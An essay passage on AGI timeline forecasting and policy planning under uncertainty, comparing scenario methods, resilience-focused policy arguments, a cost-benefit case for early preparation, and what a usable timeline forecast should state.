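CFG filtered out futures in which the American and Chinese governments race all-out without AI that can automate research, which alone removed 128 of the 512 combinations. RAND's exercise with the $200 billion Chinese project comes close to one of these excluded futures, since China starts the project before anyone claims to have AGI. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered the harmful versions more relevant to policy, not because it thought the harmless ones unlikely. That choice is sensible for finding dangers, but it means a reader can't infer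 how likely a bad ending is from the number of bad endings.

CFG chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios because it wanted readers to take each one seriously. A planner with a limited budget will still have to assign some, even if only by deciding which scenario to prepare for first. Question clusters would help, but not immediately, because the scenarios start out similar. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in CFG's slowest scenarios and 3.5-fold in its fastest, so after one year its size differs by a factor of only 1.4, which outsiders could easily miss.

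A single long scenario also has advantages, because its detail can turn up consequences that a short sketch would miss. Five people spent more than half a year on AI 2027, and few organisations could put that much work into each of ten scenarios. Kokotajlo would like readers to have a tree of scenarios, but when his group held a contest for other scenarios, it received only about 15 entries, mostly of low quality. The most practical approach for a planner is probably to test policies against several short scenarios and use one long one to look for surprises.

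### Policies for many dates, or for the earliest?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against building policy around early AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt even very useful technology. But their policy argument doesn't require everyone to share that expectation. Because people disagree so deeply about the future of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that do some good in most futures and little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples include AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection, technical expertise inside government and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

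They mainly argue against restricting powerful AI to a few closely supervised developers. This policy might prevent a catastrophe if superintelligence is near, but otherwise it concentrates power in a few companies and makes society more fragile by leaving it dependent on a few systems. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience, on the grounds that what a country gains from AI depends on how much is left after accidents, misuse and disruption.

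The case for preparing for early dates rests on unequal costs. Preparation is worth its price if:

chance of early AGI × damage that preparation would prevent > cost of preparing

If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, it pays off whenever early AGI is more than 5% likely. A planner whose median date for AGI is 2045 could easily put the chance of early AGI above 5%. If AGI arrives late, the government still has its trained evaluators and monitoring systems.

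Sarma and colleagues accept some of this argument but point out that if the damage is large enough, the formula justifies almost any expense, however unlikely early AGI is. They add that the harm caution does is easy to underestimate, because nobody can list the research that a badly designed rule discouraged. They favor preparing for the shorter plausible timelines in security, where being unprepared would do the most harm, and using measures that work across timelines nearly everywhere else.

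The two camps have found a good deal to agree on. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that strong AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They supported transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to be able to track what AI companies are doing and detect a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

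A government could do all of that without choosing a date. But people will still disagree about measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a long pause or strict limits on who may train large models, because the case for those depends partly on how likely early AGI is.

### What a usable timeline should state

Someone who wants others to plan with a timeline should first explain what its date is for. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes AI 2040 as a wish list and a road map, so nobody should quote 2040 as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The rest fits on a page, as in this invented example for AGI by the end of 2030.

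| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | AI that can do more than half of today's paid cognitive work, measured by wages, at least as well as the people who do it now, whether or not employers use it |
| Probability | 40% by the end of 2030, 75% by the end of 2050 |
| Assumptions | No government-imposed pause, no war over Taiwan, and training compute that at least triples each year |
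| Waypoints | End of 2027: METR's 50% horizon passes 90 hours. End of 2028: AI leads over half the research at a top company. End of 2029: AI completes most week-long office projects outside software in an independent test |
| What would prove it wrong | If the horizon is below 90 hours at the end of 2027, the 2030 figure falls to 15% or less. If AI also fails the 2029 test, the author withdraws the date |

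Authors most often leave out the last row. No single event can refute a 40% forecast, since the author already thought AGI would more likely than not come later. But an author can commit to how far the number will fall after a given result, and readers can check whether it does. Authors also need to say in advance what a broken assumption would excuse, because otherwise they could blame every missed waypoint on one and never be shown wrong. If a government imposes a pause in 2028, for example, the forecast for 2030 no longer applies, but the 2027 waypoint still counts.
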